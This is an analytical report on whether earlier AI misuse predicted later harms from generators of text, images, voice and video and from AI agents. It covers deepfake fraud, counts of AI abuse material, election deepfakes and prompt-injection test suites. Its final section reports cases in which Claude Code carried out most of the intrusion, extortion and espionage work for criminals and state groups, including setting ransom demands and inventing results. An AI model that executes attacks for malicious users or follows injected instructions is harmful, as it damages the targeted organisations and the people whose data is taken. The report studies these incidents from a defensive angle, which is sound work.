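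Cost is a better explanation than danger for OpenAI's decision to shut down Sora. Downloads had peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025, and by January the app was outside the top 100 on Apple's American store. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shut Sora down because it used too much computing power. An article quoted in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026) adds that Sora brought in too little money to justify the computing power and had fallen behind competing models. The day before announcing the closure, OpenAI had published advice on using Sora safely, which would be odd if it had already decided that the app was too dangerous.

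The Sora app's closure doesn't show that its safeguards failed. The app was open for less than seven months after Sora 2 came out, which is a short time to judge them. The closure also didn't take video generators off the market. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes xAI and Google continuing with theirs while OpenAI planned a return.

### The Hong Kong video call

In early February 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud that seemed to confirm fears about AI video. An employee in a multinational company's finance department received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with fake versions of the officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million. In May, the British engineering firm Arup confirmed that it was the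 victim.

Text-to-video models probably had nothing to do with this. Sora's first preview came later that month, and the models then available to the public were much too poor. The method more likely descends from the face-swapping software of 2017. In a live face-swap, a program tracks the impostor's face on camera and replaces it, frame by frame, with the target's face, keeping the impostor's expressions and mouth movements. The impostor can therefore hold a conversation, which isn't possible with the finished clip that a text-to-video model produces.

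The police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public videos of the executives, without needing a live swap. According to the police, the figures on the screen mostly gave orders before the call ended abruptly, which may not seem strange to an employee used to listening to senior managers.

A forecaster could have predicted the fraud quite well from the British energy company that paid out in 2019 after a phone call from someone posing as its boss. In both cases, the fraudsters imitated a superior and demanded an urgent payment. The size of the loss, roughly 100 times the energy company's, would have been the only surprise.

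The best safeguard also carries over from one case to the other. A rule that employees must confirm any large payment by calling a number the company already holds works the same way whether the fraudster used an email, a cloned voice or a faked meeting. The company controls this rule whatever the fraudster uses, which isn't true of a filter built into one generator.

### From abuse images to abuse videos

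The forecast that AI-generated CSAM would move from still images to video is easier to test, because the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has counted both. Its analysts found no AI videos when they examined a dark web forum in October 2023. They found nine when they returned in March and April 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Grim Report Discovers First AI-Generated Child Sex Abuse Videos* (2024).

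IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that the first examples were face-swaps, in which offenders had put a known victim's face onto adult pornography. Soon afterwards, analysts saw an entirely synthetic video, though it looked more like a jerky series of photographs. By 2025, offenders were producing realistic videos of known victims in new scenes and sharing models that let others do the same.

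In 2024, IWF's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* warned that offenders were getting better and faster tools. As a forecast of the type of harm this deserves little credit, since the first videos already existed. But it came before there were many of them, as the counts show:

| Period | AI videos | Realistic AI images |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 2 | – |
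| All of 2024 | 13 | About 7,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 1,286 | – |
| All of 2025 | 3,443 | About 4,500 |
| January–June 2026 | – | 6,310 |

The half-year video counts come from The Christian Institute's *AI-made videos of child sex abuse rocket online* (2025), which relays the IWF's figures. The number of images in 2024 is inferred from IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which counts 8,029 images and videos in 2025, up 14% from 2024. The 2024 total must therefore have been roughly 7,000, nearly all of it still images.

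If these figures are right, the number of realistic AI images the IWF identified fell by about a third in 2025, and video accounted for all of the overall increase. This suggests that offenders were replacing images with video, although *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found more AI images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The 2026 figures exclude video, so 2025 is the last year for which images and video can be compared.

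The increase in AI-generated videos, from 13 to 3,443 in a year, is more than 260-fold partly because the starting number was so small. The early counts are also inconsistent. The IWF counted two videos in the first half of 2024, yet its analysts had found nine on a single forum that spring, so the totals evidently depend on which searches they include. The increase is still large despite these problems. The 3,443 videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos that the IWF assessed in 2025, compared with almost none the year before.

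Offenders can ask a generator for anything, and the IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the other videos.

The precedent of still images correctly predicted the type of harm and some of its details, including the use of known victims. It was less reliable on timing. AI images went from obviously flawed to convincing in about six months, but large numbers of synthetic videos appeared only roughly a year after the first crude one. One plausible reason is that good open-weight video models came late. The Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba released theirs in December 2024 and February 2025, just before the numbers rose, although the counts don't show which tools offenders used.

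Makers of nudification tools also moved from images to video. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that such apps can now produce sexual videos of anyone with a picture online. The makers already had customers and only needed to add a video model.

In 2025 Derek Ray-Hill, the charity's interim chief executive, said it was inevitable that criminals would one day be able to make feature-length films of this kind. The forecast remains unresolved, and it will be hard to prove wrong because Ray-Hill gave no date.

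### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

People have predicted that deepfakes would disrupt elections since at least 2018, when some bet on it. They made the prediction more forcefully in 2024, which was supposed to be the year of the "first AI election" in the United States, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed every example of AI use in elections worldwide that the magazine *Wired* had collected in 2024, and found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

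For the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost at most a few hundred dollars each. People were already making many such "cheap fakes". In one, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated material in the misinformation it documented about the US election.

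Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a shortage of fakes was never what limited misinformation. Misinformation succeeds mainly with people who already agree with it, and they don't need it to be well produced. Extra fakes compete for the same people's attention, so making fakes easier to produce should change few votes. Kapoor and Narayanan found the same fear of fakes before the 2020 election and at the releases of GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA, a text model with open weights. They found a similar fear in 1912, when a bill in Congress would have made it a crime to retouch photographs without the subject's consent.

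Their cost estimate counts against the main fear in 2024, that AI gave well-funded propagandists a power they had lacked. It is less decisive for people with little money, because a few hundred dollars per fake is a small expense for a political party but a lot for a bored student. An actor also doesn't look exactly like the candidate.

Other counts from that year were also low. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a study by the International Panel on the Information Environment, which found 215 cases of deceptive election deepfakes across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections. Meta found that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms.

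The first of these figures must be far below the number of deepfakes that existed. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) collected 231 confirmed deepfakes about the US presidential election alone, from May to December 2024. That is more than the other study found in 50 countries, though that study counted incidents rather than individual items. Of the 231, 169 were images, 24 were audio clips, and 38, or about a sixth, were videos, the medium that forecasters had worried about most since 2017.

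Postiglione and colleagues also found that deepfakes became more frequent, and drew more likes and comments, shortly before major events such as debates and party conventions. The timing suggests that some creators knew when an audience would be paying attention. These findings don't show that viewers believed the deepfakes, since people also share fakes because they are funny.

Researchers disagree about why there was not more deception. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) draws on accounts from people who make political content and from the journalists and fact-checkers who try to counter deception. It found that influencers and political consultants mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because they wanted to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Kapoor and Narayanan instead emphasize cost and distribution. *Generative Propaganda*'s explanation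 leads to a different forecast. If creators hold back because they fear the consequences, deception should increase wherever the consequences become milder.

### The 2026 midterms

The campaign for the November 2026 US midterm elections fits that second forecast fairly well. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 advertisements containing AI-generated material. Most carried no disclosure. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) described attack advertisements showing defaced Bibles, expensive dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

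The 220 advertisements are not all deepfakes, because AI-generated material can be as harmless as a background. Candidates and political groups were openly behind them, and Raw Story, a left-leaning site, attributed the trend to Republican campaigns and their allies. Forecasters in 2018 and 2019 had mostly imagined hidden propagandists and foreign governments. Unlike those groups, campaigns can pay to put a video in front of voters. If distribution is what limits misinformation, deepfakes should be most effective in political advertising.

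Campaigns also faced little legal risk. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) noted that no federal rules governed the use of AI in political advertising. Once one side had used it without serious punishment, doing the same probably also posed less risk to a campaign's reputation.

Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories for small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. Although the operation used text rather than video, it weakens the argument that AI only cuts the cost of producing propaganda, because convincing writing also helped the operators reach those outlets' readers.

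There is still no good evidence that any of this changed the result. The advertisements appeared too close to the vote for anyone to measure their effect beforehand. The national result would be a crude test, because an advertisement might have moved a few thousand votes in one state while opinion elsewhere moved much further the other way. Only a study of particular races could detect such an effect.

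### Small effects on elections, large effects on people

On the evidence so far, the forecast that deepfakes would disrupt elections has been wrong about scale at least three times, in 2018, 2020 and 2024. But a fake can wreck someone's life without changing any votes, and studies that look for a change in the overall result would miss that harm. For example, a candidate who appears to deface a Bible in a fake video still has to live, after the election, among neighbours who watched it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that sexual images and CSAM are real dangers, but exclude them from their argument as different in kind.

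They also exclude the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a dishonest person gains when the public knows videos can be faked. A politician caught on camera can call the recording AI-generated, and some people will believe it. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts worried voters would begin to doubt genuine footage. As an example of the new advertisements, she cited a deepfake in the Texas contest between Ken Paxton and James Talarico.

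The liar's dividend is unusually hard to count because it involves real recordings being dismissed as fake, and deepfake databases contain only fakes. The suspicion about President Bongo's address in Gabon is still among the clearest cases. Warnings about deepfakes may add to the problem, since voters who have heard that any video could be fake can use that as an excuse to dismiss one they dislike.

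Ordinary voters still cannot easily check whether a video is genuine. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated it themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot about a damaging clip may therefore get a confident answer that a fake is genuine or that a genuine clip is fake.

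## How well each modality predicted the next

One way to compare precedents is to count how people misused text, image, voice and video generators over the same period. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, found cases using software that scans news sites, blogs and social media, and through their own searches. Two of them read each report and recorded the tactics involved.

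Nearly nine in ten cases exploited a generator's ordinary abilities, and the rest attacked the system itself. The researchers sorted the ordinary kind into ten tactics. *Impersonation* means acting as a real person, as in the robocalls that used Joe Biden's voice. *Appropriated likeness* is a fixed depiction of a real person, such as an altered photograph in which detained Indian wrestlers appear to smile. *Sockpuppeting* uses invented people, *falsification* fabricates evidence or events, and *counterfeit* imitates a brand or an original work. One case could involve several tactics, so the 191 cases produced 258 links between a tactic and a modality:

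| Tactic | Text | Image | Audio | Video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 3 | 4 | 28 | 21 | 56 |
| Sockpuppeting | 18 | 17 | 7 | 6 | 48 |
| Scaling and amplification | 24 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 44 |
| Falsification | 12 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 34 |
| NCII | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Appropriated likeness | 4 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| CSAM | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
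| Targeting and personalisation | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Counterfeit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 78 | 86 | 51 | 43 | 258 |

### How much the modalities overlap

The calculation that follows is this report's own, not Marchal and colleagues'. It measures how similar the mix of tactics is in two modalities. Divide each count by its column total to get a share, take the smaller of the two shares for each tactic, and add these up:

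overlap = sum over all tactics of the smaller share

Two modalities with identical mixes would score 100%, and two with no tactic in common would score 0%. For voice (the audio column) and video, it works out like this:

| Tactic | Voice | Video | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 28/51 = 54.9% | 21/43 = 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Sockpuppeting | 7/51 = 13.7% | 6/43 = 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Scaling and amplification | 4/51 = 7.8% | 1/43 = 2.3% | 2.3% |
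| Falsification | 4/51 = 7.8% | 2/43 = 4.7% | 4.7% |
| NCII | 1/51 = 2.0% | 11/43 = 25.6% | 2.0% |
| Appropriated likeness | 2/51 = 3.9% | 2/43 = 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 3/51 = 5.9% | 0 | 0 |
| CSAM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeting and personalisation | 2/51 = 3.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfeit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap | | | 75.4% |

Whether an overlap of 75% is high depends on how well an uninformed guess would do. A forecaster who knew only the list of ten tactics might guess that each would make up 10% of the misuse. The last column below gives the overlap between that guess and the newer modality's actual mix.

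| Precedent and newer modality | Overlap | Equal guess |
|---|---|---|
| Text for image | 66% | 67% |
| Text for voice | 48% | 51% |
| Image for voice | 42% | 51% |
| Text for video | 31% | 42% |
| Image for video | 43% | 42% |
| Voice for video | 75% | 42% |

Voice, used to predict video, is the only precedent that clearly beats the equal guess. Text predicts images fairly well, but no better than the equal guess does. The equal guess benefits somewhat from hindsight, because Marchal and colleagues revised their list of tactics as they read the cases. Even so, a forecaster who applied the mix of misuse in one modality unchanged to another would usually have done no better than the equal guess.

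Impersonation explains most of the pattern. It accounts for more than half of the links for voice and almost half of those for video, but less than 5% for images or text. An impersonator can use a voice or a moving face to give an order or ask for money, but can't do this with a still picture. If we leave impersonation out and recalculate the shares, the overlap between voice and video falls from 75% to 54%.

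Sexual imagery of adults makes up 26% of the video links and 13% of the image links, but no more than 2% for voice or text, because it needs a visible body. Video therefore resembles voice in impersonation and images in sexual imagery. A forecaster who asked which capabilities made each older harm possible, and whether video shared them, would have expected both impersonation and sexual abuse. Someone looking for the single most similar modality would have missed one of the two.

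### Limits of the comparison

The image and video result depends partly on how the categories are defined. A fake photograph of a politician counts as appropriated likeness, but a fake speech counts as impersonation. Merging the two categories raises the overlap between images and video from 43% to 52%, and lowers the overlap for an equal guess across the tactics, of which there are now nine, to 40%, so the precedent then does better than guessing. The overlap between voice and video barely changes.

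A single tactic can also cover different harms. Marchal and colleagues linked impersonation to scams 22 times and to the manipulation of opinion 20 times. A scam that robs a grandmother and a faked speech by a candidate therefore count as the same tactic, though they harm different people and call for different safeguards.

Because the counts are small, two samples of this size would overlap by only about 80% on average even if voice and video misuse had the same underlying mix, so the 75% may understate the similarity. But a fake video with cloned speech may have gone into both columns, which would inflate the figure. The difference in sexual imagery, 11 links out of 43 against one out of 51, is too large to put down to chance. However, journalists chose which cases to report, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that sensational cases and those that directly affect what people see and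 hear probably got more attention.

The most serious problem is that all of the cases come from one 14-month period. The overlap between text and images is the same whichever came first, so it can't show whether harms in one predicted harms in the other or were merely similar. For example, the table has nine links between CSAM and images and none between CSAM and video. A forecaster who relied on the video column in March 2024 would have expected few AI-generated CSAM videos, but the Internet Watch Foundation found 3,443 the following year. The image column was a better predictor, even though images and video had little overlap at the time.

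Marchal and colleagues, whose cases mostly involved models that took typed prompts, expected models that also accept images and video to bring new patterns of misuse. Grok's photo editing later partly confirmed this. People were already undressing strangers in photos, but the new pattern was to ask for it in a public reply, where the picture then appeared.

Li and colleagues provide a partial check on these findings, since they coded their 499 incidents independently and also found that the harms depended heavily on the type of output. They compared their results with an analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving AI systems of every kind, most of which unintentionally harmed the person using the system. In the generative AI incidents, most victims had never used the system, and malicious use was the most common failure. The two teams used different methods, so the difference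 may be smaller than it looks. Still, a forecaster who used harms from older kinds of AI to predict those from generative AI would probably have misjudged who would be harmed.

### Research on the wrong fakes

Choosing a poor precedent can misdirect years of research. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) sorted 438 deepfake detection papers from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of the 389 papers on a specific threat, 276 (71%) concerned fake videos of public figures and 111 concerned audio. One concerned fake sexual images of classmates or acquaintances, one concerned fakes spread through private messages, and none concerned live impersonation.

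The field grew out of the pornographic face-swaps of 2017. According to Raza, researchers continued to model the threat as a recognisable person's face in a video, while policy writers added politicians as the targets. Later test collections copied the earlier ones. The face-swaps correctly predicted sexual abuse, but much of the research carried over only their most visible features.

Raza's evidence is stronger on research than on harm. The paper uses the Internet Watch Foundation's counts of CSAM to show growth in peer-made sexual images, but analysts who find that material online may not know whether a classmate made it. The South Korean school scandal of August 2024 is a better example. It involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. Raza also cites the FBI to claim that voice-clone calls are the fastest-growing deepfake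 harm by reported losses, but the FBI's figures don't separate cloned voices from other uses of AI.

The imbalance also doesn't prove that researchers failed to foresee the other harms. Some may have studied politicians because they had the data. Videos of celebrities are easy to collect and share, but telephone companies and the police hold the recordings of scams, and nobody can build an open collection of CSAM. Better detection would also protect victims of fraud more than victims of sexual deepfakes, who suffer even when everyone knows the picture is fake.

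### Safeguards, from images to video

Images were a much better precedent for video on safeguards. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) started from the contrast between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They knew of no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people, although testers had got some explicit pictures past its filters. Stable Diffusion also came with a filter, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. A month after Stable Diffusion's release, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach this kind of model a new face from three to five photographs, so the targets no longer had to be famous.

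If the same causes were at work in video, a few capable models with open weights and weak protections should have become the main tools for sexual videos. Kamachee and colleagues looked for this in late 2025. They took ten popular families of open-weight video models and counted how often each came up in searches of pornographic and ordinary forums on Reddit, and of Civitai, the main site for sharing modified models. They also searched an archive of Civitai's models. The results for two families were very different:

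| Share of search hits | Ordinary content | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x, on Reddit | 16% | 40% |
| Wan 2.x, among models on Civitai and the archive | 41% | 62% |
| Mochi 1, on Reddit | 4% | 0.2% |
| Mochi 1, among models on Civitai and the archive | 14% | 0.7% |

Mochi 1 has open weights, as does Alibaba's Wan, but people seeking sexual content mostly ignored it, so open weights alone don't determine how people use a model. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers' choices about training data and safeguards explain much of the difference in use. They may be right, but the counts can't separate the effect of those choices from the effect of quality, since users might have preferred the model with better pictures. The counts also cover all sexual content, most of which may not depict real people, so Kamachee and colleagues had to assume that the same models are popular for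 deepfakes.

The paper appeared after the number of abuse videos had already risen sharply, so it explains the pattern more than it forecasts it. But the evidence about Stable Diffusion was available by 2023, well before Alibaba released Wan. A developer who had studied that evidence could have predicted that users would remove a detachable filter.

### Ranking past incidents for a new product

The forecasters so far chose their precedents by judgement. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built software that selects them. A user describes a new AI product, and the software returns the five past incidents most relevant to its risks. The full collection has 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products.

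GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, first described every product and incident using eight features, such as the type of technology and the field of use. It then rated 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from 1 to 5 on six questions about how well they fitted together. Tang and colleagues averaged the six ratings and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

label = (average rating − 1) / 4

They then trained a simpler model to reproduce these labels:

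score = σ(sum of the weights of all matching features + 0.503 × text similarity + b)

A feature adds its weight only if the product and the incident have the same value for it. Text similarity measures how alike the two descriptions are, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a number between 0 and 1. The table gives these weights and those from a later version with 13 more features.

| Feature | Weight | Weight in later version |
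|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | 0.791 |
| Application domain | 1.058 | 0.823 |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | 0.774 |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | 0.839 |
| Output type | 0.762 | 0.405 |
| Target user group | 0.650 | 0.469 |
| Model class | 0.632 | 0.220 |
| Interaction modality | 0.489 | 0.369 |

A pair that would score 0.20 without a match on technology type or interaction modality would score about 0.45 if it matched on technology type, but only 0.29 if it matched on interaction modality. "Interaction modality" here means how people operate the product, for instance by typing or speaking, not what it produces, so the smaller increase doesn't show that modality hardly matters. Output type is closer to the sense of modality that matters for deepfakes, though it includes broad categories such as "generation", and technology type also captures part of that sense. The weights changed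 considerably when the researchers added features such as the kind of harm and the way the system failed, so how much each similarity appears to matter depends on which features are included.

Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens's ranking against a simpler method that picked incidents only by the similarity of their descriptions. For 50 products that were not in the training data, they had GPT-4o choose between unlabeled suggestions from the two methods. It chose the RiskLens suggestion in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2%. For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens suggested a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing messages, while the simpler method suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous physical challenge to a user.

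The advantage persisted on newer products. Tang and colleagues trained the model on data up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o rated the model's top suggestion as better in 128 cases (85.3%). The share of products classed as autonomous agents had meanwhile risen from 1% to 18%.

None of this tests whether the harms later occurred. GPT-4o supplied the features, the training labels and the verdicts, so the high win rate partly means that the software had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's relevance judgements. A human check of 50 comparisons, which also judged relevance, matched GPT-4o's verdicts 86% of the time, but one of the researchers made those judgements and another reviewed them.

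A proper test would use only the incidents listed by the day a product came out, record the five suggestions, and check two years later for harms involving that product. The dates in the collection could be used to begin such a test, but most small products will never appear in an incident database, even if they cause harm. The software also can't suggest a harm that has no recorded incident, a limitation Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

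### What companies told investors

*Whose Risks Count?* looked for signs that companies learn from one another's AI incidents. It examined filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which registered companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. It compared 1,901 AI incidents since 2016 with the filings of the companies that had supplied or used the systems, sorting both into 24 types of risk.

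In 950 incidents (50%), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular report. In another 845 (44.5%) it disclosed the risk both before and after, in 99 (5.2%) only afterwards, and in the remaining seven only beforehand. The figures cover all kinds of AI, including Tesla's driver assistance, so they can't show whether companies learned anything about video from image generators. Companies disclosed the risk neither before nor after in 42% of the incidents involving fraud and manipulation, compared with 97% of those involving disinformation or surveillance.

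Companies may have foreseen more harms than the 50% suggests, because the law concerns harm to investors. A company may foresee that people will use its product to deceive voters and decide, perhaps correctly, that this will cost shareholders very little. Google, for example, held back Imagen Video in 2022 partly for fear of fake and hateful content. Yet the securities filings of its parent company, Alphabet, had not disclosed the relevant type of risk before any of its incidents in a group that includes disinformation.

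Whether a company reports an incident also depends on its size, because one that would ruin a start-up may be too small to mention in Amazon's accounts. The study covers only companies that file with the commission, so it leaves out OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

Disclosure is equally weak evidence that a company foresaw a harm. Almost half of the valid matches the researchers checked relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A lawyer can write "our AI may produce harmful content" without thinking of a particular harm. The results also depend on how finely one sorts the risks. The share that companies never disclosed falls from 50% to 42% with seven broad types instead of 24, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts.

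Changes in disclosure after an incident are more informative. In 1,049 incidents, the company had not already disclosed that type of risk. It disclosed the risk by its next report in only 9% of these cases. Companies began disclosing many more AI risks after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they did so at around the same time, which looks more like a response to public attention than to their own incidents.

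### Scoring the four generators

The table scores each precedent against a baseline forecaster who knows only that old crimes continue with new tools. This forecaster gives no dates, expects harm on roughly the existing scale, and assumes existing rules and protections will work about as well as before. "Better" means the closest earlier cases supported a more specific forecast that turned out to be right. "Worse" means relying on them would have led to a less accurate forecast than the baseline. The scores are judgements, and some are close calls.

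Precedent predicted the type of harm best when both the older and newer generators could show a person's body. For text and voice, it improved predictions only slightly over the baseline.

Predictions of timing were poor throughout, mostly because forecasters gave no dates, and because the delay depended on how easily people could get a tool. Predictions of scale were no better. According to Kamachee and colleagues, reports to the main US hotline for child exploitation that involved generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These reports also cover things other than images, such as guides to grooming children, but nothing in the record of face-swaps suggested such a large number. For elections, the small effect of earlier fakes was a good guide to 2024, but the baseline supported the same prediction, and many forecasters ignored both.

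Particular safeguards, such as OpenAI's limits on the length of text, carried over worst, as had seemed likely. The broader lesson that nobody can recall openly released code or models carried over well. It held for the face-swapping code on GitHub in 2018, Stable Diffusion in 2022 and open-weight video models in 2025. Abraham and colleagues found a similar contrast in the incident record. Reported self-driving incidents rose and fell with successive crises, while deepfake incidents rose to a higher level and stayed there.

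| Generator and its main precedents | Type of harm | Timing | Scale | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (face-swaps, human propaganda) | No better: spam, phishing and propaganda were old practices | Untested: no dated forecast | Worse: OpenAI expected too much propaganda and too little spam | Worse: limits on length had little effect |
| Image (face-swaps, text generators) | Better: sexual images of women, made without consent | No better: delays ran from days to half a year | No better: earlier counts were far too low | Better: hosted filters helped, and nobody could recall open models |
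| Voice (face-swaps, telephone fraud) | No better: fraud was obvious, and face-swaps pointed to the wrong harm | Untested: no dated forecast | Unknown: victims don't notice good clones | Slightly better: rivals soon offered what OpenAI withheld |
| Video (image generators, cloned voices) | Better: both sexual abuse and the impersonation of executives | Worse: abuse videos took longer to spread than images had | No better: right about elections, but so was the baseline | Better: open models became the main tools for sexual video |

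## AI agents, 2025–2026

Text, image, voice and video generators make something that a person then has to use. Somebody has to send a phishing email, or a lawyer has to file an invented court ruling, before it does harm. An AI agent can take that step itself. The agent's software runs a language model in a loop, in which the model chooses a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and chooses again until the task seems finished. To do this, the agent needs credentials, which are the passwords and keys that open accounts, and delegated authority, which is permission to act for somebody without asking about every step.

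How much damage an agent can do depends heavily on what it can access. If a chatbot wrongly says that a database is safe to delete, the user may still check before deleting it. An agent that makes the same mistake and has the right password can delete the database immediately. Delegating the work to an agent also removes a person who might have noticed the mistake or, if the work is a crime, backed out.

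### Forecasts that assumed an attacker

Criminals had already used chatbots to help with phishing, fraud and malware, so the obvious forecast was that they would use agents for the same things. Brundage and colleagues had given the reasoning in 2018, when they argued that automation would let one criminal attack many targets and still take as much care over each. The argument applies to agents better than to chatbots, because someone still has to copy a chatbot's email into a mail program and send it.

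The test suites that researchers built for agents in 2024 are a reasonable substitute for dated forecasts, because their designers had to decide which failures to look for. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. InjecAgent has 1,054 *prompt injection* cases, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. AgentDojo has 629 attack cases and 97 harmless tasks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests from its own user.

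In each suite, the danger comes from an attacker or a malicious user. None of the three was designed to test whether an agent given a legitimate task would cause damage on its own, though other people may well have worried about such accidents. The suites contain no dates or estimates of scale, so we can score them only on the type of harm.

### Criminals and spies

The forecast of misuse came true. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a cybercriminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally more. Claude did much of the work inside the victims' networks and analysed their stolen financial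 records to work out how much to demand.

Other cases in the report are closer to what people had done with chatbots. North Korean workers used Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, and someone with few technical skills sold ransomware that Claude had helped write.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided what data to take.

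By the following year, Anthropic was finding similar methods among much less powerful groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares four of them with the two earlier campaigns.

| Who | Aim | Scale | The model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cybercriminal (2025) | Extortion | At least 17 organisations | Much of the intrusion work, and advice on ransoms |
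| Chinese state-sponsored group (2025) | Espionage | About 30 targets, a handful of successes | 80–90% of tactical work |
| Russian-speaking group with apparent state links (2026) | Espionage, mainly about Ukraine | More than 20 targets | Work at every stage, with people mostly adjusting the system |
| Suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters gang (2026) | Data theft | About 200 customers of one software provider | Nearly all the work |
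| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates (2026) | Espionage | About 50 targets | Research and collection that continued while the operators were away |
| One French-speaking activist (2026) | Political | Parties, media and think tanks; about 140,000 records from one platform | Management of several agents at once |

These cases are atypical. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, sees only how people use Claude, and sells AI for cyber defence. Its figure of 80 to 90% also excludes the choice of targets, which may have taken little time but determined who was harmed.

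*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. Four in five had misused Claude Code, a coding agent, but most criminals with access to an agent still used it for the kinds of tasks people also did with chatbots. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network they had broken into.

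By the second half of the year, phishing had become somewhat less common and work inside victims' networks more common. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher had risen from 33% to 56%, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase.

A baseline forecaster would also have predicted extortion, espionage and fraud, so the chatbot precedent deserves only modest credit for predicting these types of harm. Brundage and colleagues' forecast about automation was more specific and did better. The Chinese group's campaign relied mostly on existing open-source tools, which is compatible with OpenAI's view that its models had given attackers no new offensive abilities. The group gained labour from Claude, but Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check them.

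Criminals began to steal access to AI itself, which would have been hard to predict from misuse of chatbots or image generators. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so those customers paid for the computing and appeared to be responsible for the activity. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

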